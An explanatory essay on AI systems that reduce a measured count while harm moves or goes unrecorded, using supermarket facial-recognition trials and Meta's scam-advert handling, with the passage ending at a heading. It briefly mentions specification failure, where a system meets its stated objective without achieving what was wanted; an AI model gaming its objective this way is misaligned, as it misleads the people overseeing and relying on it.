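# When AI systems reduce the measured symptom and leave the underlying problem

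## What a falling count can mean

Shops, banks, social media companies, police forces and AI developers use AI to reduce theft, fraud, scams, harmful posts, street crime and unsafe chatbot answers. They usually judge these systems by a count, such as the number of logged incidents, alerts, removed posts or failed tests. When the count falls, they tend to report that the problem has shrunk. Often it has, but the count can also fall while just as many people are harmed as before, and nobody can tell from the count alone which has happened.

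Suppose a shop installs cameras linked to face-recognition software, and the number of thefts its staff log falls from 100 a month to 60. Nobody knows whether the thieves have given up stealing or are now stealing from the chemist across the road.

The shop is invented, but similar real cases exist. Sainsbury's (2026) reported in *We must put safety first in our stores* that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% in the two British supermarkets where it trialled face recognition, and that 92% of offenders did not return. The company did not report where those offenders went instead, or how similar shops without the system fared over the same months. It has since decided to extend the system to 200 supermarkets, according to Retail Systems' *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition rollout to 200 supermarkets*.

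Logged thefts are a symptom measure, the visible count by which people judge a deployment. The underlying harm is the damage to people that the deployment ought to reduce, wherever it occurs and whether or not anyone records it. Here it is the losses of shopkeepers and the threats and injuries their staff suffer, in this shop and in every other. The shop's owner is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and decides what it should achieve. Deployers see the symptom measure every week, but they see only part of the underlying harm and hardly any of what occurs outside their own premises.

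A cause, finally, is a condition that keeps producing the harm. The European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN, 2022) gives the example of a burglar who breaks into houses to pay for an addiction. A better lock can prevent a burglary, but it does nothing about the addiction, so the burglar still has a reason to try somewhere else.

### Four readings

A fall in logged thefts can mean any of these:

- Harm prevented: people who would have stolen no longer steal anywhere.
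- Harm moved: the same people now steal from a shop without cameras.
- Harm no longer recorded: theft goes on as before, but staff stop writing up the small cases.
- Harm redefined: management tells staff to enter anything worth less than £20 as "stock loss" and to keep the word "theft" for the rest.

A count can fall for several reasons in the same month. If the log shows 40 fewer thefts, perhaps 15 never happened, 15 happened across the road, and staff left out or relabelled the other 10. The deployer would report a drop of 40, although thefts in the town would have fallen by only 15.

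The number of thefts in the shop's log is the number that occurred multiplied by the share that staff recorded. Suppose the shop had 200 thefts a month and staff logged half, so the log showed 100. If the cameras cut thefts to 120 and staff still log half, the log falls to 60. It also falls to 60 if thefts stay at 200 and staff log only 30% of them. But if the cameras cut thefts to 120 and also help staff notice five in every six, the log stays at 100, and a manager might scrap a system that works.

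Press reports and official figures have the same problem. Sledge (2026), in *Sainsbury's rolls out facial recognition to more stores after crime falls sharply*, described the supermarket's 46% as a fall in recorded incidents, but the company's own announcement omitted the word "recorded". Police in England and Wales recorded more than 516,000 shoplifting offences in 2024, 20% more than the year before. Yet the Office for National Statistics warned that police-recorded crime is generally a poor guide to trends, as Biometric Update's *Retailers attempt to bridge disconnect on facial recognition to fight theft* noted. If shopkeepers report a larger share of thefts, the figure rises even if the number of thefts stays the same.

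These problems are not unique to AI, but an AI system often detects the harm, acts on it, and also supplies the figures people use to judge the system. In the shop, the software compares each face at the door with a list of known offenders and alerts the staff to a match. The staff respond and log the result. If a thief turns back at the door, the log does not show whether he went home or to a shop across the road. A thief who covers his face may not set off an alert, and if staff have come to rely on alerts, they may never log his theft. Requiring a closer match before the software sends an alert will reduce the number of alerts without changing who walks in. A deployer who removes a type of conduct from what the software looks for has redefined the harm, perhaps for good privacy reasons.

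The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) treats the plentiful data from such systems as an opportunity for evaluators. That seems right, as long as evaluators remember that a detector's records cover only what it detects. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) makes a similar point about AI regulation, arguing conceptually and without data that compliance can rise while harm moves elsewhere or disappears from view.

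### How harm moves, and how benefits spread

Criminologists have studied the second reading for decades and call it displacement. *Defining Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, uses the term for a shift of crime to another place, time, target, offence or tactic as a result of an effort to prevent it. Some lists add a sixth type, in which a different person commits the crime.

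| Type | What changes | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The location | The thief goes to the chemist across the road |
| Time | The hour or day | The thief comes late, when nobody is watching for alerts |
| Method | The way of doing it | The thief wears a mask |
| Target | What or whom the offender picks | The thief leaves the guarded spirits and takes cosmetics |
| Type of offence | The crime itself | The thief turns from shoplifting to refund fraud |
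| Different offender | The person | A newcomer takes over from a thief whom staff have barred |

Sources disagree on whether the last row counts as displacement. Guerette's *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion* includes it as an occasional sixth type, while the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls it "replacement" and reserves "displacement" for changes that offenders make to carry on offending. The distinction matters more to anyone trying to trace the harm than to the victims, because following the original thief will not lead to the newcomer.

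The harm can also shift to different people. EUCPN imagines a campaign against pickpockets run by universities, after which the pickpockets turn from students to the elderly. The universities would see a success. Criminologists call displacement "malign" when it makes matters worse in this way, or when crime becomes more serious, more frequent, or more concentrated on a few victims. They call it "benign" when the displaced crime does less harm than before, as when robbers take to petty theft or a drug market leaves a residential street for a remote one. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, crime falls by 100 offences in the area that police treated, but displacement adds 50 in another area. The net reduction of 50 is still worthwhile, but it is half of what a count confined to the treated area would suggest.

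A deployer may have little reason to look beyond that area. Guerette quotes a police officer who accepted that offenders would go elsewhere, "but as long as it is outside of our jurisdiction, we don't care". A supermarket chain's equivalent jurisdiction ends at the doors of its own shops.

The evidence suggests that prevented crime moves in this way less often than people long assumed. They thought nearly all of it did, for the same reason as in the example of the burglar and his addiction: if the cause remains, so does the offender's motive, and he will find another crime to commit. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, by Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, describes this as one of the most common criticisms of policing that concentrates on particular places. In 2008 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational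 crime prevention, which means measures that make an offence harder or riskier on the spot, such as locks, lighting and cameras. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's summary, researchers who looked for displacement found it 26% of the time. They found shifts in time most often (36%), then shifts in target (33%), type of offence (26%), place (23%) and method (22%).

These percentages give the share of checks in which researchers saw some displacement, not the amount of crime that moved. The studies also predate today's AI systems, and a thief may have different options against a watchlist shared by many shops than against a lock. Still, the studies show that leaving a cause untouched does not always send all of the harm elsewhere.

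The same review found the opposite of displacement, called diffusion of benefits, about as often, in 27% of checks. Diffusion means that harm also decreases outside the area or group that the deployer treated. For example, a thief who does not know which shops on a street have cameras may avoid the whole street, so the shops without cameras benefit too. Diffusion can also reach other hours, targets and offences, as when a project against commercial burglary reduces shoplifting. A deployer who counts only its own incidents can therefore understate what it achieved as easily as overstate it.

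### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The people whose work the count measures respond to a new system, just as thieves do. Two well-known laws describe what may then go wrong.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had previously had the steadiest relationship with total income in the economy. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, drew a general lesson from this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed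 upon ...".

Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when people collected the data. Britain's broad money supply had looked predictable while the authorities limited bank lending. After they lifted the limits in 1971, banks began to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates, and within a couple of years the old equation had failed. In the shop, 100 logged thefts may have consistently meant about 200 real ones each month while staff kept the log for their own use. Once head office ranks its shops by the log, managers have a reason to leave cases out, and the old ratio no longer holds.

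In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, so it is best taken as a warning about a tendency. The entry adds that the authority that sets a target often wants to show that it has met the target, and may change its own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others to claim success. The usual retellings leave this out. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

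Campbell's law covers the corruption of a measure, much as Goodhart's law does, but adds damage to the work being measured. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in the 1970s that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

His example of police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, shows how pressure to improve a figure can corrupt both the figure and the work it measures. Forces under pressure to raise the rate sometimes failed to record complaints, or delayed recording them until they had solved the case, which made the rate unreliable. In some places, a burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. This raised the rate but undermined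 justice, because it reduced a guilty man's sentence and presumably made the people who had committed those other burglaries less likely to be caught.

Other cases that Campbell collected closely match the third and fourth readings. He judged that President Nixon's well-publicised crackdown on crime mainly changed the crime figures, because police recorded fewer offences and moved others into less serious categories. In a schools experiment in Texarkana, private contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught them the answers to questions on it. The contractors replied that a better score on that test was the agreed goal. This resembles what AI researchers call specification failure, where a system meets its stated objective but that objective is not what anyone wanted. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal, so it shows that these things happen but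 not how often.

### What would have happened anyway

The cameras may also have had nothing to do with the fall. Perhaps the police arrested a local gang in the same month. An impact evaluation estimates what an intervention changed, compared with what would have happened without it. Since nobody can observe the same shop in the same months without its cameras, evaluators usually look for a comparison group of similar people or places that did not receive the intervention. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's manual on evaluation, explains that the two groups should be effectively identical, typically through random assignment, or should differ in known ways that the analysis can take into account. If logged thefts in similar shops without cameras also started at 100 a month and fell to 75, the best estimate of the cameras' effect is 15 fewer logged thefts a month,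 not the 40 suggested by the shop's own before-and-after figures.

Even this estimate counts only logged thefts, so any errors in the logs carry over into it. It also assumes that the cameras did not affect thefts at the other shops. If thieves moved from the shop with cameras to the comparison shops, thefts there would rise, the gap would widen, and the cameras would seem to have prevented thefts that they had only displaced. HM Treasury calls a related problem contamination and advises evaluators to minimise mixing between the groups. As of July 2025, evaluators had carried out few impact evaluations of AI systems of any kind, according to the *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*.

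## Facial recognition against shoplifting and violence in supermarkets

Supermarkets in New Zealand and Britain already run systems much like the one in the invented shop. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand cooperative with more than 300 stores, tried facial recognition in 25 of its supermarkets between 8 February and 7 September 2024. The country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, had recommended the trial and held an inquiry alongside it. The analytics firm Scarlatti evaluated the results.

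### From the watchlist to the door

Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out the steps that equipped stores now follow:

1. Someone assaults or threatens people in the store, damages property, steals high-value goods, or comes back in defiance of a ban. Staff take that person's picture from the security cameras and add it to the store's watchlist, once two authorised employees agree that the person qualifies.
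2. A camera captures the face of everyone who enters. The software converts each face into a template, an encrypted digital signature that it can compare with the templates on the watchlist.
3. If no comparison reaches the match threshold, now 93%, the software deletes the image and the template within a minute.
4. If a comparison does reach it, the software sends staff an alert.
5. Two trained employees check the match by eye, and they take no action unless both accept it.
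6. If both accept it, staff may watch the person, approach him or ask him to leave. They then record what happened.

The threshold sets how closely two images must match, not the probability that they show the same person. The trial began with a threshold of 90%, yet staff confirmed only 1,208 of its 1,742 alerts, or 69%. Foodstuffs has since raised the threshold on the advice of Scarlatti and the Commissioner. A higher threshold flags fewer innocent shoppers but also misses more listed offenders.

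The system can act only on people who have already caused trouble in that shop. From 2023 to 2025, repeat offenders committed 58% of the recorded incidents in the equipped stores, so at least four in ten incidents came from people no watchlist could have flagged.

The lists also leave out children and people with disabilities. Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company that began its own trial in Christchurch in October 2025, admitted that six of the ten worst offenders across its stores were under 18, according to RNZ's *Facial recognition report shows teenagers are worst threat to South Island supermarkets* (2025). The company said its trial was about adult repeat offenders and was no less useful for leaving minors out. That is a fair defence of the trial, but leaving minors out also means the cameras cannot do much about some of the people staff have most reason to fear.

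### Where the 16% came from

According to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024), Scarlatti estimated that the system reduced serious harmful behaviour in the trial stores by 16%, or around 100 incidents of assault, abuse and other aggressive or disorderly conduct. Staff approached the flagged person after about half of the alerts. Scarlatti's director, Adam Barker, attributed around half of the reduction to these approaches and the rest to offenders not coming back.

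When a guard meets a man on the watchlist at the door and he leaves, the shop avoids whatever he would have done there that day. He can still go to another shop, but someone has seen him and recorded the visit. The second half of the reduction comes from men who stay away. They leave no trace in the shop's records, so the shop can't tell whether they have stopped offending or now threaten cashiers at a rival supermarket.

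Each store kept its own watchlist, and RNZ (2025) counted the ban on sharing them among the trial's privacy safeguards. If someone on one store's list walked into another Foodstuffs store, even another of the 25 in the trial, the software there did not flag them. Foodstuffs has kept this rule. It protects people from a ban that follows them around town, which matters a lot to anyone listed by mistake, but it also makes displacement very hard to detect.

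The benefits are less likely to have spread to other shops, because Foodstuffs puts large signs at the entrances of stores that use facial recognition and publishes a list of them. Anyone who wants to avoid the cameras can easily find out where they are.

The company may already have part of the answer. It reports that repeat offenders committed 47% of recorded incidents across all its stores, a figure it could only calculate by linking incidents to people. The same records might show whether people on one store's watchlist started to appear in incident reports from other Foodstuffs stores nearby, though they would not cover competitors' stores.

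The chain's published totals can't reliably show whether incidents moved to other stores. Half of 100 incidents is 50, or about two per store over the whole trial. The company's stores recorded more than 9,600 incidents between April and September 2024, so if all 50 had moved to other Foodstuffs stores, the total would have risen by about half of one per cent.

### Why the 41% rise does not settle the matter

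According to the announcement of the 16% reduction, staff across all Foodstuffs North Island stores recorded 4,933 retail crime incidents in July to September 2024, 41% more than in the same quarter of 2023. This increase could raise the suspicion that the cameras had pushed crime into the other stores.

The timing does not fit that explanation. A 41% rise implies about 3,500 incidents in the 2023 quarter. The stores recorded 4,710 in April to June 2024, which Foodstuffs North Island described as a quarterly fall of 8%, so the count for January to March must have been about 5,100. Most of the rise had therefore happened by the quarter in which the trial began, on 8 February, and recorded crime fell slightly in the next quarter. The trial also covered only 25 of more than 300 stores, which could hardly have moved the total that far.

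The rise shows how little the trial could do for the chain as a whole. It may also reflect fuller reporting, since the figure comes from staff reports. The increase has slowed. The stores recorded 18,217 incidents of theft and harmful behaviour in 2025, up 3.4% on the year before.

### What became of the comparison stores

With crime changing this quickly, the estimate depends heavily on a good comparison group. Scarlatti's original plan apparently included one. But according to *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, by the privacy advocate Mary Sagen, the stores without face recognition lost enthusiasm and stopped reporting regularly. Sagen cites paragraphs 116 to 120 of the Commissioner's inquiry report and writes that the study became a "non-random controlled trial comparing how outcomes changed over time".

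Sagen wants the technology stopped, and her account is second-hand. Her wording also leaves unclear how much weight the comparison stores still carried in the final estimate. But if she is right about the reporting, the estimated benefit of the cameras could be too low or too high. Comparison stores that stopped recording incidents would have looked safer than they were, making the trial stores look worse by comparison and understating the benefit. If Scarlatti instead relied mostly on earlier figures from the trial stores, the estimate depends heavily on which months it chose. A later fall would look bigger measured against early 2024, when recorded crime across the chain was high, than against the middle of 2023.

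Scarlatti's comparison of sales does seem to have held up. It found no detectable change in the trial stores relative to other Foodstuffs stores, which suggests that few customers left because of the cameras. Tills record every sale regardless of a manager's interest in the trial, whereas incident reports depend on someone writing them.

Despite the weaknesses, the Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, accepted that the cameras had made "a clear difference" in the trial stores, especially to the most violent incidents. interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets* gives the figures behind this. In the first half of the trial, 12 of 85 incidents involved physical violence, compared with 1 of 48 in the second half. The drop is encouraging, but both periods had cameras, and there were only 13 violent incidents in total, so the arrest of two or three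 people could account for much of it. The 133 incidents are also far fewer than the roughly 500 that Scarlatti's estimate implies for the trial stores, and presumably cover only some of the serious harm there.

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island's FRT trial starts today*, Webster also asked whether face recognition made a "practical and statistically significant difference" to crime in Foodstuffs North Island supermarkets, relative to less intrusive options. That question doesn't cover thefts at competitors' stores. The Office's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) advised "a degree of caution" about the results because the software's lack of training data from New Zealand could bias it against Māori and Pacific people. Sagen adds that without good comparison stores, nobody could say whether more guards would have worked as well. This seems the stronger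 half of her criticism, since the regulator had asked for a comparison with such alternatives.

### How many incidents did the cameras prevent?

In September 2024, the company first estimated that 25 stores had avoided 130 incidents. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* questions this estimate because the company had reported exactly 130 incidents of assault or abuse across all 320 of its stores in the six months to March 2024.

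The two figures probably count different things. If 100 avoided incidents amount to a 16% reduction, the trial stores would otherwise have had about 625 serious incidents, nearly five times the earlier figure for the entire chain. Scarlatti's category included disorderly conduct, which is far more common than assault. Staff in a trial may also report incidents they would normally let pass. Consumer NZ asked for the data and for the number of incidents the company had expected in the trial stores, but the company refused, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. All the company's stores recorded only 40 assaults between July and September 2024, so most of the 100 avoided incidents must have been abuse and disorder. These are distressing for checkout staff, but many readers would not picture them on seeing "serious harm".

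The estimate has changed several times since:

| Published | Period | Serious incidents avoided | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Trial, early results | 130 | Not given |
| December 2024 | Trial, final results | Around 100 | 16% |
| August 2026 | Trial, as later restated | About 115 | 16% |
| August 2026 | Start of trial to early July 2026 | About 369 | 13% |

On the latest figures, the cameras prevented about 16 serious incidents a month during the trial and about 12 a month afterwards. Sagen predicted a decline like this, arguing that the deterrent effect of cameras tends to wear off. But the estimates are rough enough that the difference could be due to chance, and the number of incidents that would have happened without the cameras may also have changed.

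Scarlatti also estimates that, over the whole period to July 2026, face recognition reduced shoplifting in the equipped stores by 23% and breaches of trespass notices, the formal bans that stores issue, by 31%. Face recognition helps staff spot banned people they would previously have missed, so recorded breaches should have risen if those people had kept coming as often. The 31% reduction is therefore fairly good evidence that banned people came less often, but it is also consistent with their having gone to other shops instead.

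The cameras also caused some harm. Scarlatti counted nine people whom staff approached by mistake, about one in every hundred approaches. Staff asked two of the nine to leave. Staff told one misidentified customer, a Māori woman in Rotorua, to leave even though she had shown them identification. Sagen counts 117 potential failures, but in 104 of these the store's notes were unclear or incomplete. Those 104 cases are evidence of poor record-keeping more than of wronged customers, although with such poor records nobody can be sure that the true number of mistaken approaches was nine.

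The South Island trial provided even less evidence. Foodstuffs South Island reported 531 confirmed matches in three stores over three months, no misidentifications, and fewer threatening incidents, and staff said repeat offenders were less likely to return. The company gave no figure for the reduction and mentioned no comparison stores. The matches average about 59 per store each month, compared with about seven in the North Island trial, so whatever the reason for the difference, many known offenders were still entering the stores.

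### Sainsbury's and a shared watchlist

Sainsbury's began its trial in September 2025 at two stores, in Sydenham, London, and Oldfield Park, Bath. Four months later it announced the 46% reduction, but not the number of incidents behind it. With only two stores, an unusual autumn could easily have affected the result. The percentage also combines different offences, including theft and antisocial behaviour, so nobody outside the company can tell whether violence fell by more or less than 46%, or at all.

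A fall in violence and abuse across British retail may explain part of the change. In January 2026 Sainsbury's cited a figure of 2,000 incidents a day in the country's shops, from the British Retail Consortium, a trade body. By April, when Sainsbury's published *Putting safety first* (2026), the consortium had published a newer survey with a figure of 1,600, a fifth lower. If violence and abuse were still falling during the trial, the two stores would probably have seen some improvement without cameras.

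The claim that 92% of offenders did not return should be compared with how many would have returned without the system. Some people steal from a supermarket once and never go back. The company did not give the return rate for similar offenders before the trial, or say how long it waited before counting someone as gone. Someone added to the list in December had only a few weeks to return before the January announcement. The cameras could also miss an offender who returned with his face covered. By April, with the system in 40 stores, the claim was that "more than 90% of banned offenders" had not returned. The figure is still useful to a store manager who wants to keep particular people out.

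Sainsbury's buys the technology from Facewatch, whose database works differently from the lists in New Zealand. It includes people suspected of offences at other shops in the Facewatch network, such as Budgens convenience stores, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury's triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*. A thief who moves from one Facewatch customer to another may therefore set off an alert at the second. This should reduce displacement within the network, so that more of any remaining displacement falls on shops outside it. Facewatch is now trying to sell its system to pharmacies, so they may soon have cameras too.

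Facewatch says it sent shops 55,462 alerts in May 2026 that a known offender had come in, a record for the company. It is hard to tell from this total whether the system is succeeding or failing, because more cameras and longer watchlists produce more alerts, one persistent person can set off dozens, and walking into a shop is not a crime. Still, the total is a reason not to assume that someone who has stopped visiting one supermarket has stopped visiting shops altogether. Nick Fisher, Facewatch's chief executive, said that the company had helped retailers prevent an estimated £64 million of theft in a year. Any such estimate depends on what the people who set off alerts would otherwise have stolen, and on whether they stole it somewhere else.

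### What several nearby stores could reveal

After the first trial, Sainsbury's extended the system to five more London stores, in Dalston, Elephant and Castle, Ladbroke Grove, Camden and Whitechapel. It said this would help it understand what happens when several stores in the same area adopt face recognition at once. By July 2026 more than 55 stores had the system, and another 150 were due to get it before Christmas.

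Nearby stores that share a watchlist could directly detect a banned person who has moved to another store, which the New Zealand trial could not do. For example, staff in Dalston might ban a man in March, and the software might recognise him in Whitechapel in April. That one sighting would prove little, since he may have shopped in both places all along. But if people start to appear in Whitechapel soon after Dalston bans them, and seldom appeared there before, the ban has probably sent them there. The company would have to compare their visits before and after each ban, so the Whitechapel cameras must have been running for some time before the Dalston ban.

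Adding up incidents across the group would also help. A thief who moves between two Sainsbury's stores makes one look better and the other worse, but leaves the total unchanged. The total would still leave out thefts at the Co-op next door. Central London has so many other shops that thieves could abandon all five stores without walking far, and all five would report fewer incidents. To find out whether thieves had moved to other shops, Sainsbury's would need its neighbours' incident records, ideally including some from before the cameras arrived.

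The opportunity to compare shops with and without face recognition may not last, as more chains are installing it. Tesco will adopt non-live face recognition in 3,000 stores, along with Auror, a platform that retailers use to record and share information about crime, according to *Daily Mail – Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026), from the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Non-live software searches recorded images after an incident instead of sending an alert when someone walks in. It could in principle trace one offender through the records of many stores, which would make displacement within Tesco easier to study.

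### The case for protecting one's own staff

A supermarket can reasonably protect its cashiers without knowing what is happening elsewhere in town. In a survey by the shopworkers' union Usdaw, cited by Sainsbury's, 78% of shopworkers had faced verbal abuse, 54% had been threatened and 11% had been assaulted. Foodstuffs says police have told its stores that they do not attend thefts under NZ$1,000, so staff deal with most offenders alone. Julian Benefield, the company's general counsel, says keeping staff and customers safe is a moral and legal duty. He is surely right, and an employer who could keep out a known attacker but chose not to would be hard to defend.

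Some violence is also tied to a particular place. A man who comes back to shout at the guard who banned him has a quarrel with that guard, and if he cannot get in, the quarrel may well end. The shop has then prevented harm rather than moved it. Violence that arises from theft is more likely to move elsewhere, because a thief who tries another shop may threaten whoever stops him there. Foodstuffs describes theft as often a lead indicator of other harmful behaviour, so a good part of the violence in its stores may be of this second kind.

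Critics of the cameras care about staff too, but they object that every customer has to submit to a face scan because a few people steal, and that errors harm innocent people. SC Media's *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026) mentions a shopper whom staff wrongly ejected after an alert. The objection is about fairness, so it would apply even if the cameras had cut crime everywhere.

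The Foodstuffs trial gives reasonable support to the retailers' claim that face recognition makes their own shops safer for the people who work there. Politicians have drawn a broader conclusion. After the Commissioner's report, New Zealand's justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, called face recognition "an effective way of combating retail crime". Supporting that claim would require finding out what happened in the other shops.

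### Why people go on stealing

How likely a banned person is to steal elsewhere depends on why he steals. Someone who steals to pay for heroin or crack cocaine will probably try the next shop. Someone who steals for an organised reseller has a buyer waiting. If the cameras start to recognise him, the buyer can send someone who isn't on a watchlist. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing would call this replacement. A parent who took baby formula because the money ran out might steal it elsewhere, but might also borrow or go to a food bank.

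The results from Foodstuffs and Sainsbury's do not sort offenders by motive, so we cannot tell how many of the people who stayed away belonged to each group. Sagen blames much of the recent trouble in New Zealand's supermarkets on job losses, unemployment and the cost of living since the pandemic, and criticises the Commissioner for overlooking them. Her explanation is plausible, but she offers no evidence linking it to the thefts in these stores. Foodstuffs accepts that it needs several kinds of measures, and the others it lists include more guards, better store layouts and fog cannons, which fill a small shop with fog during a raid. These all make theft harder without reducing people's reasons to steal.

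Other programmes address the reasons people steal. A clinic can prescribe methadone to someone dependent on heroin, so that he no longer needs money for the next dose. If he then steals less, every shop he used to steal from benefits, whether or not it has cameras. Help with debts or food might do the same for people who steal out of hardship, and police who shut down a reseller remove a buyer for stolen goods. These measures take time and don't work for everyone. Some people drop out of treatment, and an appointment next month does not protect a cashier from a violent man tonight. A town could therefore reasonably want both cameras and programmes like these.

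A supermarket has much less reason to pay for the clinic. If treatment stops a man from stealing at ten shops, nine-tenths of the benefit may go to other shopkeepers, and the supermarket's own log will barely change. If cameras drive him to the other nine shops instead, his thefts disappear from the supermarket's log even though he is still stealing. A chain that compares the two by logged thefts in its own stores will choose the cameras even where treatment would have prevented far more theft.

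## Scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram

Taiwan forced Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to check who its advertisers were. Meta's advertising system then showed the scam adverts blocked in Taiwan to people in other countries instead. The company's staff could trace these adverts because the same system places adverts in every country where Meta does business.

Most of the evidence comes from internal Meta documents that the news agency Reuters described in four articles in November and December 2025. The articles won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes have republished them. A document from December 2024 estimated that Meta showed its users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, meaning adverts with clear signs of fraud. The estimate seems to count every time an advert was shown, not the number of different adverts. Another document projected that adverts for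 scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called that projection "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true share was lower, but declined to give a newer figure. He also said the documents gave a selective view of the company's work against fraud.

### How Meta places an advert and how it blocks one

An advertiser sets a budget and chooses the countries where the advert should run. Whenever someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta holds an instant auction among the adverts it could show them. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, the system weighs the advertiser's bid, how likely the user is to engage with the advert, and the advert's quality and relevance. Jon Loomer Digital, a site for advertisers, explains that the engagement estimate may depend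 on what the user has engaged with before.

Suppose a scammer bids $20 for every person who fills in a form. If the system estimates a one in a hundred chance that a user will fill it in, showing that user the advert is worth about 20 cents to the scammer. If the user has often answered such adverts, the estimate might rise to one in twenty. Showing the advert is then worth a dollar, and the scammer can outbid an honest shop. This is presumably why people who click on scam adverts tend to see more of them, a pattern described in Meta's documents.

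Other automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. Meta bans an advertiser only when that estimate reaches 95%. If the estimate is lower but still worrying, Meta charges the advertiser more to win ad auctions, a practice it calls "penalty bids". The high threshold protects honest businesses from bans, but it also lets a lot of fraud through. If the systems accurately rate each of 100 advertisers as 90% likely to be committing fraud, about 90 of them are doing so, and all 100 can keep advertising. Penalty bids should make their adverts appear less often. Stone said tests of the policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

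A national verification rule shuts an unverified advertiser out of the auctions only for users in that country, whereas a ban stops the account from advertising anywhere. If the advertiser had chosen Taiwan, India and Brazil, and only Taiwan requires verification, the system can spend the whole budget in India and Brazil, even if the advertiser doesn't notice the change.

Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, saw this as an advertiser in November 2025. He made adverts offering an implausible return of 10% a week and placed them through agencies that rented out accounts belonging to Meta's Chinese partners. Meta's system did not let him target Taiwan or Singapore, which require verification, but it accepted the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil. The adverts appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen inquiries. He told the people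 who inquired that he was a reporter. Meta's AI tools also offered him ten new versions of his adverts, including one with the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

### Japan: cleaning up the search results

In the spring of 2024, adverts impersonating well-known people to promote investments spread across Meta's platforms in Japan. *A Study on Inpersonate Online Ads* (Shibuya and Nakazato, 2024) found 2,141 of them in the month from 21 March, most of which sent people to the messaging app LINE. On 21 June, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asked the large platforms to act, according to its summary *なりすまし広告詐欺等に対する総務省の取組について* (2026).

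Meta feared that Japan would go further and make it verify every advertiser. Its staff had noticed that Japanese regulators were searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of the adverts on its platforms, as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. According to Carrier Management, a trade magazine that reprinted the Reuters article, the staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan most often used to find scam adverts in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted every advert that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such adverts in a week, and none in the last four days.

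The government noticed the improvement. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a prominent legislator from the governing party, told a local news outlet that fraudulent adverts were already decreasing. Japan did not make verification compulsory.

Some of this improvement was real, because every advert that staff deleted also stopped running on Facebook and Instagram, so nobody else could lose money to it. Stone told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about removing scam adverts from the library, and that it was "disingenuous" to suggest otherwise. He said Meta's teams check the library regularly because fewer scam adverts there means fewer on the platform.

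He is right that there were fewer scam adverts, but nobody can work out how many fewer from the search results. Suppose 10,000 scam adverts are running in Japan and the regulators' usual searches turn up 1,000 of them. If staff delete those 1,000, the regulators see a fall of 100% when the true fall is 10%, because 9,000 adverts are still running. Before the clean-up, the searches gave regulators a rough but fairly representative sample of what was on the platform. Once staff were cleaning exactly the part that regulators looked at, the results showed very little about the rest. Goodhart's law predicts this, though there is rarely such a clear record of people doing it on purpose.

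The documents suggest that staff understood the difference between reducing scam adverts and making them harder to find. They wrote about managing the "prevalence perception" of scam adverts and making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta then used the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, with a list of keywords for each country chosen to match what its regulators might search for.

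Staff also changed the library so that any advert appearing in a new search went through Meta's fraud checks again. This probably removed some real scams that the first check had missed. But only adverts that appear in searches get the second check, so search results will tend to contain a smaller share of scams than the platform as a whole, even when a regulator uses keywords that Meta has never guessed.

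The effect on victims is less clear. Japanese police record how the scammer in each investment fraud first made contact. A newsletter from Shizuoka Prefecture (2025) reports that contact through banner adverts, a category that includes impersonation adverts, rose from January to April 2024 and began to fall in May. Direct messages increased, and from July they were the most common first contact. Scammers appear to have switched from paying for adverts to messaging people directly, but the messages could also have come from different scammers, and the fall in adverts began before the ministry made its request in June. In 2024 as a whole, police recorded more than 10,000 investment and romance frauds linked to social media, with losses of ¥127.2 billion, according to The Japan Times.

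### Taiwan: where the blocked adverts went

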